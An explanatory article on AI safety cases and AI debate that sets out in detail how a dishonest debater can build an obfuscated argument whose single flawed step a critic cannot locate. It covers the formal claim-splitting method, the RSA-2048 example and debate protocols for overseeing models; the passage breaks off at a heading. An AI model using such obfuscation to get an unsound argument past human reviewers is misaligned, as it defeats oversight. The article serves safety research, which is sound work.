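# Obfuscated arguments in long AI-written safety cases

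## Safety cases, AI debate and the question they raise together

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars, and regulators read them before letting the systems operate. Since about 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been adapting the practice to the most capable AI models, and language models have started to draft parts of these documents. Together, these developments raise the question of whether an AI could write an unsound safety case so long and plausible that a critic who suspects it is wrong cannot show where.

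A case is unsound when its conclusion depends on at least one false claim or failed inference. Human authors write unsound cases too, and human reviewers miss flaws in them. The argument that AI authors could make this problem worse comes mostly from research on AI debate, in which two models argue and a weaker judge decides between them.

### What goes into a safety case

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the builders of high-rise blocks adopted the method later. The definition they quote requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe in its operating environment. Because the case must be comprehensible, one that no reviewer can follow falls short of the definition even if its conclusion is true. Safety cases are a type of assurance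 case, a wider class that also covers security, reliability and other properties.

The organisation that builds a system normally writes the safety case and reviews it internally, and a certification authority then accepts it or sends it back. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), the authority decides by checking whether the case contains major flaws in reasoning or weaknesses in evidence.

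Long arguments in ordinary prose are hard to follow, so engineers often draw them. The most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), lays the argument out as a tree. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, gives the reasoning by which several sub-claims together establish the claim above them. A solution, drawn as a circle, is a piece of evidence such as a test result or a formal review. At the side of the tree, the author can add context (the setting in which a claim should hold), assumptions (things taken as true without argument) and justifications (reasons for the author's choices). The author keeps splitting claims until each branch reaches a leaf claim, which rests directly on evidence or judgement.

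A small invented case shows the parts at work. Suppose a company wants an AI coding agent to work on its software around the clock, with no engineer approving each change. The top claim, G0, is that the agent, running on the company's code under the current monitoring, is acceptably unlikely to do serious damage. The strategy is to follow an attempt at damage from its start and argue that something stops it in time. Four sub-claims carry the argument:

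- **G1.** The company's hazard list covers every way in which the agent could do serious damage. The evidence is a hazard analysis by the security engineers.
- **G2.** An automated monitor reliably flags attempts at any hazard on the list. The evidence is a trial in which the monitor flagged 198 of 200 staged attempts.
- **G3.** After a flag, an engineer halts the agent before the damage happens. The evidence is a set of timed drills.
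- **G4.** The staged attempts were at least as hard to spot as any that the agent would make in earnest. The evidence is the judgement of the people who staged them.

The context would name the model version and the sandbox, the closed-off computing environment it runs in. One assumption would be that the logs the monitor reads are complete. The argument is conjunctive, meaning it fails if any one of its sub-claims is false. If the hazard list leaves out a route, the monitor's score on the listed routes doesn't cover the missing one. The agent might still be harmless, but the case would no longer give a reason to think so.

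### Defeaters

A critic objects to a case by stating a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. An extension to GSN lets the critic write the defeater as its own goal, with a link marking it as a challenge to the element it disputes.

Yu and colleagues describe two kinds of defeater. A rebuttal is a counter-argument with its own support. If the critic finds a log from last month showing that the agent copied a set of passwords and the monitor raised no alert, that log is direct evidence against G2. An undercutting defeater is a further fact that weakens the argument without showing that the claim is false. If the engineers who tuned the monitor also wrote the 200 staged attempts, a reviewer can infer little from the score of 198 about other kinds of attempts, though G2 may still be true.

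Both objections apply to specific points in the tree, so the author can respond to them there, for instance by running a new trial. A critic who feels sure that G0 is false but has no log or awkward fact to cite can object only to the top claim, which to a reviewer looks much like ordinary scepticism.

### How long the documents get

A real case would have to split these four sub-claims further. G2 alone needs a claim for each hazard, and each of those needs claims about how the engineers designed the trial and whether the monitor has changed since. If every claim splits into four, five rounds of splitting produce 1,024 leaf claims. Yu and colleagues, drawing on 2019 work by Maksimov and colleagues, give the example of an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers of a case that size first have to find the argument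 in the paperwork, which the field calls industrial archaeology, and some check the presentation instead of the argument.

AI developers are also producing long documents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions a 186-page report in which Anthropic laid out the safeguards for its most capable models.

### Who writes them for AI

In 2024 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, began a programme of safety case "sketches", which were partial arguments, with many details guessed, about models more advanced than any that existed. The institute thought full cases for such models were impossible at the time because AI safety was not well enough understood. For the models of 2024, a simpler argument was enough for the gravest risks, because tests showed that the models lacked the dangerous abilities. Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template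 for frontier AI*, developed a reusable template for this argument, applied to cyberattacks. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the argument no longer works, and the case has to rely on safeguards such as the monitor in G2.

Developers have since written documents of their own. In 2025, Google DeepMind produced a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. Barrett (2026) and other outside reviewers assessed it with an established assurance method and raised concerns they considered important. Anthropic (2023) introduced a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised several times, most recently in July 2026. Under this policy, the company publishes Risk Reports. The first report assesses how far Anthropic's models pose catastrophic risks, given their capabilities and the protections in place.

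OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

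The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines also require another team member to look for holes in the case and write a dissent report with an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The programme's future is uncertain because OpenAI has lost one of the people who ran it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of October 2026, that Wang co-led the safety cases programme before the company fired all three of them.

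Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in assurance, argue that work on AI uses the term "safety case" but departs from much of the method. They point out that in aerospace, an engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made once the model exists, that the developer's tests found nothing alarming. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this criticism because it calls for the argument before training continues.

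Language models already do some of the writing. Yu and colleagues list generating assurance cases, translating them into formal terms and drafting defeaters among the tasks that researchers have tried to automate. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that readers could struggle to tell the models' cases from human ones, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses the quality of the objections that models write. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a software "builder" that would automatically update a safety case after each round of design or testing.

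The opening question arises whenever a model supplies sub-claims faster than people can check them, even if it doesn't write the whole safety case. An obvious remedy is to have a second model look for flaws, which is close to what debate researchers had in mind.

### AI debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) addressed a general form of the reviewer's difficulty, which is how a person can supervise a model whose work is too complicated for that person to judge. They proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents train by playing against copies of themselves, and after training a user can take the first answer without running a debate.

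In the paper's example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to assess one small fact about passports, without comparing everything the two destinations offer. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path down it. If both debaters are strong, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go masters is better from the result of one game.

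The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is an agent's best strategy for winning. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and their own evidence was modest. They had agents argue about images of handwritten digits before a judge, a simple program that could see only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%; with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. Unlike sentences in a safety case, however, the revealed pixels could not be lies.

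### Recursive debate

Recursive debate applies the same idea to claims that have parts. One debater splits a claim into sub-claims, and the debaters then dispute one of them. The debater defending that sub-claim splits it again, and the process repeats until the debate reaches a step that a human can judge.

Counting prime numbers illustrates the general method that Irving and colleagues describe. There are 78,498 primes up to one million. Suppose Alice asserts 78,499. Bob asks for her count up to 500,000, which also fixes her count for the upper half, since the two must add up to her total. At least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 halvings, the dispute has shrunk to a single number. The judge needs only some addition and a check of whether that number is prime to catch an error of one in a count of tens of thousands.

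*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to engineering. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer challenges one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library from the one documented. A human can quickly check which version the company runs without having read the program.

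A GSN safety case already has the tree structure that such a debate needs. A critic of the coding agent's case could dispute G0 by picking G3, then make the author break G3 down into claims about particular drills. The debate could end with a human reviewer reading one timesheet. Even in a case with 1,024 leaf claims, where every claim splits into four, the critic would need only five choices to get from the top claim to a leaf.

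But the critic has to know which sub-claim to pick at each of those five forks. Bob knows which half of Alice's count is wrong because he can do the counting himself. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that dishonest human debaters could often build arguments whose fatal error was very hard to locate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), whose own argument relies on debate, treats this problem as the main threat to one of its sub-claims.

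## How an argument can be wrong with no one able to say where

Barnes and Christiano came to their finding by staging debates between human experts. Their team at OpenAI began these debates in mid-2019, using the experts as stand-ins for AI systems far more capable than any that existed. The team wanted to know whether a judge who knew little about a subject could get the right answer from two experts when one of them was trying to mislead. A physicist whose pay depends on how good an answer looks to a layperson has little reason to make sure it is correct, and training a model on a layperson's ratings creates much the same problem.

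### The physics debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first six months of this work. Two people who knew physics debated a problem from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions that need little mathematics. One defended the correct answer honestly, while the other defended a wrong answer and could use any tactic. The judge had up to ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer.

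In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, the melted ice weighs the same as the solid ice, and the escaping air weighs almost nothing. The problem was a good test because the debaters understood this and the judges found it confusing. A question about slinkies turned out to be a bad test, since videos clearly showed what the toys do but the debaters couldn't easily explain why.

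The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because debate was supposed to give honesty a built-in advantage, and a slight statistical edge would not have shown that it did. The early debates weren't reliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

Good judges were hard to find. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, tended to rush. Recruits from a similar service called Positly also judged poorly, which Barnes and Christiano blamed at least partly on inattention and weak critical reasoning. They then introduced a screening test that required candidates to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who might have solved the debate problems unaided.

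### Tricks that new rules could stop

At first the debaters took turns writing short messages, and the dishonest one could avoid awkward questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand what "varying" meant, then asked a new question to try to take control of the debate. Judges had trouble keeping track of which points each side had answered.

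The team responded by making the debates recursive. In every round, each debater made a few short claims and objected to the other's, and whoever won the last round won the debate. The debaters knew which objections were serious, but a judge who didn't know the subject could only guess, so the rules let a debater give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to pursue. An honest debater heading towards a real flaw regained those points on reaching it, while a dishonest one who kept pursuing imaginary flaws kept losing points.

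Some dishonest arguments contained only true claims, arranged to suggest a false answer. To deal with these, the team let debaters also dispute in each round which overall answer was better, given all the claims.

Ambiguous words were harder to handle. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sits lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more, but the tub needn't overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning helped defend the claim being challenged, and an honest opponent limited to 250 characters struggled to explain the switch.

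The remedy, cross-examination, requires copying the debaters, which is possible with AI systems but not with people. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't pick whichever meaning is convenient. If it answers the same way every time, the honest debater attacks the claim that this meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The human debaters approximated this by rewinding the debate when an answer was surprising, or by asking a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds.

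The team also changed how it scored probabilities. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and the honest debater says so, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% will look more accurate in 98 debates out of 100. The new rule penalised confident mistakes heavily. On a logarithmic score, for example, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points in each of those 98 debates and loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

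### The trick that remained

Most of these rules help an honest debater who knows where the flaw is. Barnes had already run into a case where the honest debater didn't know, while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one pipe than from another. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the two jets would go equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. In the dishonest role, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that the pressure must be higher in one of the pipes, so its water must go further. In the honest role, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

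The point about perpetual motion might have persuaded a judge, but only by having the judge weigh one large argument against another. Recursive debate was meant to spare judges from doing this, since they can't do it reliably in an unfamiliar subject.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could deliberately produce this situation for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples for three problems, about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each example is a tree of sub-claims that supports a wrong answer. At the early forks, it is unclear which branch contains the mistake, and the only apparent way to find it is to examine every claim in the tree.

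Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best move in a debate might take too much computation to find. Barnes and Christiano added that people could create such situations in ordinary language, using arguments that seemed hard to distinguish from honest ones.

They didn't measure how often this works. They wrote that dishonest debaters could "often" do it, but gave no success rate, either for winning debates or for hiding the flaw from other experts. In an April 2021 interview on Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, Barnes said that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. The team had written some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could produce them in general. The finding is the considered opinion of people who had run many debates, supported by a few worked examples. The argument that the problem could exist in principle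 is stronger, because it rests on logic.

### Two arguments that look alike

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is wrong but neither can find the few flawed steps responsible. They also describe a kind of honest argument that a judge would find hard to tell apart from an obfuscated one.

| | Obfuscated argument | Matching honest argument |
|---|---|---|
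| **Conclusion** | False, and both debaters know it | True, and both debaters know it |
| **Steps** | A few are flawed, which is enough to make the argument fail | All are sound, but a few flaws would make the argument fail |
| **Size** | Too large for a random search to find a flaw | Too large for a random search to rule one out |
| **What the critic tells the judge** | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't say where | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't say where |
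| **Is the critic right?** | Yes | No |
| **A step picked for checking** | Almost always correct | Always correct |

A further condition is that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that a critic would have found a flaw if there were one. If the judge could be sure of that for only one of the two arguments, a critic's failure to find a flaw would count in favour of that argument but be weak evidence for the other.

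Honest and dishonest critics can therefore both complain that an argument has a flaw they can't locate. If judges reject every argument that draws this complaint, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument without finding anything wrong with it. If they ignore the complaint, a dishonest author can get a false conclusion accepted by making the argument long enough. Calling a draw doesn't help much because, as Barnes told Filan, a form of debate is unusable if a liar can always force a draw.

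Spot checks don't help much either. Suppose an argument has 1,024 leaf claims, and a judge thinks it equally likely that all are true or that exactly one is false. The judge checks 100 of them at random and finds no error. A check like this would miss a single false leaf 90% of the time, so the judge's confidence that the argument is sound should rise only from 50% to about 53%.

### A number with no factors

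Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge to find its two large prime factors. Showing that such a number is composite, or not prime, is far easier than finding its factors. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2<sup>N−1</sup> by N always leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 15, dividing 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, by 15 leaves 4, so 15 must be composite, although the calculation doesn't produce the factors 3 and 5. A computer can quickly run this kind of test on a number as long as RSA-2048.

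When asked whether RSA-2048 has factors, the honest debater runs a primality test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The proof has two parts: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that any number the test labels composite is composite.

The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factors and splits the claim into ranges. One of the two primes must be smaller than the number's square root, so it is enough to consider possible factors up to that point. (Barnes and Christiano's version covers larger factors as well; stopping at the square root ensures that exactly one range contains a prime factor.) The dishonest debater picks a number X within the range and makes two claims:

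- RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and the square root.

If both claims were true, the conclusion would follow. The honest debater knows from the test that one of them is false but has no idea which, because the dishonest debater has chosen X to make them look equally plausible. The dishonest debater then splits the range covered by whichever claim the honest debater disputes. Someone who always knew which half to dispute could factor the number by following the smaller factor down through about a thousand halvings. The honest debater has to guess, so the chance of still being in the right range after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, and that range is still far too large to search.

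The dishonest debater can't factor RSA-2048 either, and doesn't need to. It can also make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere because the argument from ranges shows that there are no factors.

The example depends on RSA-2048 remaining unfactored, and no factorization is publicly known. The largest RSA challenge number with published factors is RSA-896, which has 270 digits. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring it with the AI model Claude on 19 September. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) extrapolates that factoring RSA-2048 by the same general method would be about 35 billion times harder. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the agents found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys in November, but that 2,048-bit keys remained secure.

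There may be more discoveries that aren't public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies didn't consider these "an immediate and widespread threat". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that the government hasn't identified the affected cryptography. If someone factored RSA-2048, the example would still work with any number that neither debater could factor.

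Barnes and Christiano didn't think their example would defeat a real debate, because its two arguments look so different. The proof that the test works is fairly short, and a judge might accept that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than the factors of a 617-digit number. The judge could then treat the dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake as good evidence that there isn't one, and draw no conclusion from the honest debater's failure to name a factor. The example shows how someone can know that one of two claims is false without knowing which, but it is a less useful guide to what a hidden flaw would look like in practice.

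### Splitting any false claim

The general method works in almost any subject. The author looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The author then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these two claims in the same way.

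Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a club's treasurer stole the takings, though both debaters know that the treasurer is innocent. The dishonest debater claims that the treasurer was in the office on Friday evening and that, if so, the treasurer must be the thief. Since the treasurer is innocent, the first claim is false if the treasurer was at home, and the second is false if the treasurer was in the office. An opponent who doesn't know where the treasurer was can't tell which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can then support the second claim with others about who had keys and who knew the alarm code, again choosing ones that neither debater can settle.

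Barnes and Christiano also set this out in formal logic. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a claim with an even chance of being true. The author argues for F by asserting "A" and "A implies F". In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, there are two possibilities:

| | "A" | "A implies F" |
|---|---|---|
| **If A is true** | True | False |
| **If A is false** | False | True |

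Exactly one part is false, and it is equally likely to be either.

Barnes and Christiano next split A into "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". The longer formula is logically equivalent to "if B is false, then A is true", so the author is arguing by cases that A holds whether B is true or false. If the author instead defended A by asserting "B" and "B implies A", there would be a false claim underneath a true one whenever A was true and B was false, and the tree would collect more errors as it grew.

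If A is true, both parts are true. If A is false, the part whose condition is met is false, and the other is true because an "if" statement counts as true when its condition isn't met. The author can split "A implies F" in the same way, using a new claim C. Exactly one of the resulting four parts is false, whichever of A, B and C are true. If each new claim has an even chance of being true regardless of the others, the false part is equally likely to be any of the four.

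Each further round of splitting doubles the number of parts. A true claim always splits into two true parts, and a false claim into one true part and one false part, so there is never more than one false part in the whole tree:

| Rounds of splitting | Leaf claims | False leaf claims | Chance that a given leaf is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 3.1% |
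| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.098% |

The honest critic is certain that F is false, but at depth 10 can truthfully say only that any particular leaf claim is 99.9% likely to be true. A critic who guesses at each of the ten forks has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf. Every other path ends at a true claim, and the judge sides with the author.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the problem as an argument with one false sub-claim that the opponent can find only by guessing. It lists ways to avoid the problem as an active area of research.

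The method depends on finding claims that neither debater can settle. A critic who could find out whether A is true would know which part to dispute, and would reach the false leaf after settling ten such claims. A long argument built from facts that the critic can look up may be tedious to check, but its flaw isn't hidden in this way.

### Objections and replies

Barnes and Christiano looked for a sign that would let a judge recognize an obfuscated argument, but didn't find a reliable one. Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. The honest argument trees they drew for comparison had already reached about 30 claims with less than half of each tree filled in. The debaters' estimates for individual leaf claims differed very little, at most between near certainty and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes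 and Christiano thought was probably more certainty than a judge could be expected to have.

Honest experts often reach an answer through shortcuts and intuition, then have to construct a longer argument for someone who doesn't share them. A dishonest argument therefore can't be identified just because it differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, a test Barnes and Christiano also considered. They add that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

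A commenter on the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was deceptive in this way. According to the reply, this is the obvious next step but probably not enough. An expert who has solved many physics problems may suspect an argument only because its approach feels messy. Even if the expert is right, they may have no evidence to show the judge.

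In principle, the expert could make one claim that the intuition had worked on the first half of all past problems and another that it had worked on the second half, and let the opponent challenge either. But nobody remembers their past problems that well, and Barnes told Filan that a model wouldn't retain such detail about its training data either. Barnes and Christiano thought debate would need to be combined with a different method to handle this kind of knowledge, but they had no workable version of one.

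The same commenter asked whether the problem might be specific to physics. We can't tell from the debates, because the published examples all come from physics. The team chose the subject partly because its concepts were unfamiliar to the judges, and this unfamiliarity probably matters more than the physics itself. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might seem suspicious if it used forces where energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. This suggests that the problem would be worse in any field where the judge lacks a feel for good arguments. The formal construction doesn't depend on physics, but it doesn't show how often real subjects contain enough suitable claims.

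It is also unclear how far results from human debaters apply to AI systems. The reply to the commenter raised the possibility that models could use this strategy even though people aren't naturally very good at it. If so, the difficulty human debaters had in producing these arguments would be weak evidence of how easily a trained model could produce them.

Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments before the debate. The honest debater could then quote any unsupported sentence and demand support for it. The person who replied agreed that this would work and said it was close to how the team expected to run debates in practice. But it works only when the argument is short enough to write out in full, and the time needed grows with the argument's length. Researchers had originally hoped that a short debate could settle an argument too long for anyone to write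 down.

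## What it costs a critic to find the flaw

That hope came from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The theory supports it only for debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, so it matters how much work an honest critic must do to identify the flawed step.

### Debaters without limits

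A task takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. If each extra bit of input doubles the work, the task takes exponential time. For an input of 100 bits, squaring the length gives 10,000 steps, while doubling the work with each bit gives about 10<sup>30</sup>. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for what is feasible, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

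Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and asked what it could decide with help. The algorithm can decide the problems in P on its own. If a model proposes solutions for it to check, it can also decide the problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it took a long time to fill in. They compared P to training a model on answers that people supply, and NP to rewarding a model for answers that people can check.

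A second model that looks for flaws lets the judge settle harder questions. Alice now needs a statement that wins whatever Bob replies, and each extra exchange adds another round of replies she must be able to answer. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding the winner of a turn-limited game of Go is an example, because a program can search every line of play while remembering only the current one. Barnes and colleagues point out that this form of debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a program could search every possible transcript in the same way, using only enough memory for one.

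Cross-examining copies of Alice raises the limit to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to write down and check. This helps with computations that pass through states too large to describe to the judge, because Alice can no longer summarise those states vaguely and fill in the details to suit whichever half of the computation Bob attacks.

The judge does very little work in these debates. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, it is about 20. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation, Bob gives the address of a result he disputes, and the judge reads the address, the result and the two values it was computed from. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing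 power, and nobody yet knows whether the figure holds for debaters with limited computing power.

### Debaters with limits

None of these results accounts for how much computation Bob needs. Suppose Alice and Bob repeat their prime-counting debate for all numbers up to 2<sup>200</sup>. The judge's job is still easy, since he only has to follow about 200 halvings and test one number at the end. But Bob must know which of Alice's counts is wrong, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take him roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps. At a billion steps a second, that is about 40 trillion years. Irving and colleagues wanted to show that, in theory, weak human supervision need not be what limits a model. They didn't expect practical models to solve everything in PSPACE.

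Partial knowledge may not help Bob much. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, both debaters know the true total for a large range and can count small ranges exactly, but can only estimate the ranges in between. Suppose Alice overstates the total by four. At each split, she slightly adjusts her estimates for both halves so they add up to her total. Bob's estimates aren't precise enough to show which half is wrong, so he has to guess. If the estimates are very accurate, ten splits leave at most four wrong counts among 1,024 small ranges, so Bob will probably end up at a correct one.

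Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters work in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes out a proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random numbers. Arthur must accept a suitable proof of a true claim more than two-thirds of the time, and any supposed proof of a false claim less than one-third of the time. Roughly, such debates can establish only conclusions whose arguments are short enough to write out and check.

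This is much less than the original proposal promised. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with enough computing power to check every step could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read both arguments in full. Debate could still verify arguments too long for an unaided person to follow, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the model.

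### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) asked how little human judgement a debate could use. In one of their examples, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It must find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks and measured final exam performance, and then analyse the results. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement.

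The theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. The debaters consult it by predicting what people would say. The judge consults it by asking actual people, and only these questions count towards the human cost. The simplest version of the debate has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including the evidence for each decision.
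2. Bob goes through the record and names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the step, asking for at most one human judgement. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If the task takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays the same whatever the size of T. For a million steps, T log T is about 20 million. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because an honest record has no wrong step for Bob to find. A false conclusion requires at least one wrong step, which Bob can find by checking each line in turn.

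Alice can also devise the plan herself. She then has to write out a justification for it, and Bob can dispute any step of that justification too.

People often disagree about questions such as whether a flaw is clear, so a second version uses probabilities. Alice might say that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls people, and Alice wins if the share is close enough to three-quarters.

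Small errors in many such estimates can add up. The guarantee depends on K, a bound on how much the final result can change when the individual probabilities change slightly. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². K can be small for an average over many people, but in a conjunctive argument, which needs all T separate judgements to be "yes", K can be about as large as T, and the method then saves no human effort.

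A fixed number of judgements can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, the judge would need to make about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed probability. Those constants come from a proof about how the number of judgements grows, and a practical version of the protocol would presumably need far fewer.

The basic guarantee requires Alice to be able to write out the full record in steps that a careful person could check, and Bob to be able to go through all of it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that debaters could apply this method to a whole tree of claims and need only one human judgement, but the debaters' work would grow with the number of leaf claims. If every claim splits into ten, a tree ten levels deep has ten billion leaf claims.

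### Answers the judge can't check directly

One objection is that some of a model's reasoning may not break down into steps that people can judge. In a 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving reply that such a breakdown should be possible in principle, because human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard assumption in computer science, an ordinary computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown.

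But a polynomial can still be enormous. If the human version takes the hundredth power of the number of steps the model takes, ten steps for the model become 10<sup>100</sup> for a person. For example, a model might learn a quick rule from its training data, while a full justification of that rule would be about as long as the data.

To represent this kind of knowledge, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle. The human oracle gives answers that people can judge directly, and the model oracle gives answers that the debating models have learned to produce. Either oracle can answer yes, no or "I don't know". The model oracle answers yes or no to every question that the human oracle does, and to some others. Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that each of the model oracle's answers can be broken down into steps that people can check, though this takes some work.

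Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, each relying on one answer from the model oracle, and each answer unpacks into another 1,000 steps. Writing out everything would take a million lines. A recursive debate with two levels seems to need only about 2,000:

1. Alice writes out the 1,000 steps of her argument, including the model's answers.
2. Bob disputes one of those answers.
3. Alice unpacks it into 1,000 steps that people can judge.
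4. Bob disputes one of these steps.
5. The judge checks that step.

The difference in length grows quickly with depth. By the same calculation, a five-level debate would need about 5,000 lines, while the full argument would need 10<sup>15</sup>.

However, the method fails even with two levels, because Alice can pretend to know things she doesn't. She can build her argument from 1,000 questions to which the model's honest answer is "I don't know", and answer each with a firm yes or no. If exactly one answer is wrong, Bob may not know which, since he has the same knowledge as Alice. As in the factoring example, he can only guess, and to be sure of finding the mistake he would have to examine all 1,000 answers, which again means going through a million lines.

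### Testing Alice with planted problems

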